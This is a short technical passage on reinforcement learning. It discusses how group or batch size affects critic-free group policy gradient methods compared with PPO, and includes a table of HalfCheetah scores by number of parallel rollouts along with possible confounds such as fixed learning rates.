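Groups of 8 generally did better than larger groups of up to 64, even after equal numbers of updates, which conflicts with the larger study. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that mixing different starting states caused this. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger mixed group should still give a more accurate average. They also kept the learning rate fixed as the groups grew, which may have made the larger groups perform worse.

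Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, had already seen the ranking change with batch size. Their critic-free method subtracts the average return of all parallel rollouts at the same time step. After 200 rounds of training on HalfCheetah, the scores were:

| Parallel rollouts | Critic-free method | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 679 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 |
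| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 |

PPO outscored GRPO with 1 and 4 rollouts but trailed it from 16 onwards. PPO's score fell by almost half between 4 and 16 rollouts, despite four times as much data. Chen and colleagues used standard PPO settings at every batch size, so part of GRPO's lead may come from settings that didn't suit PPO's larger batches.
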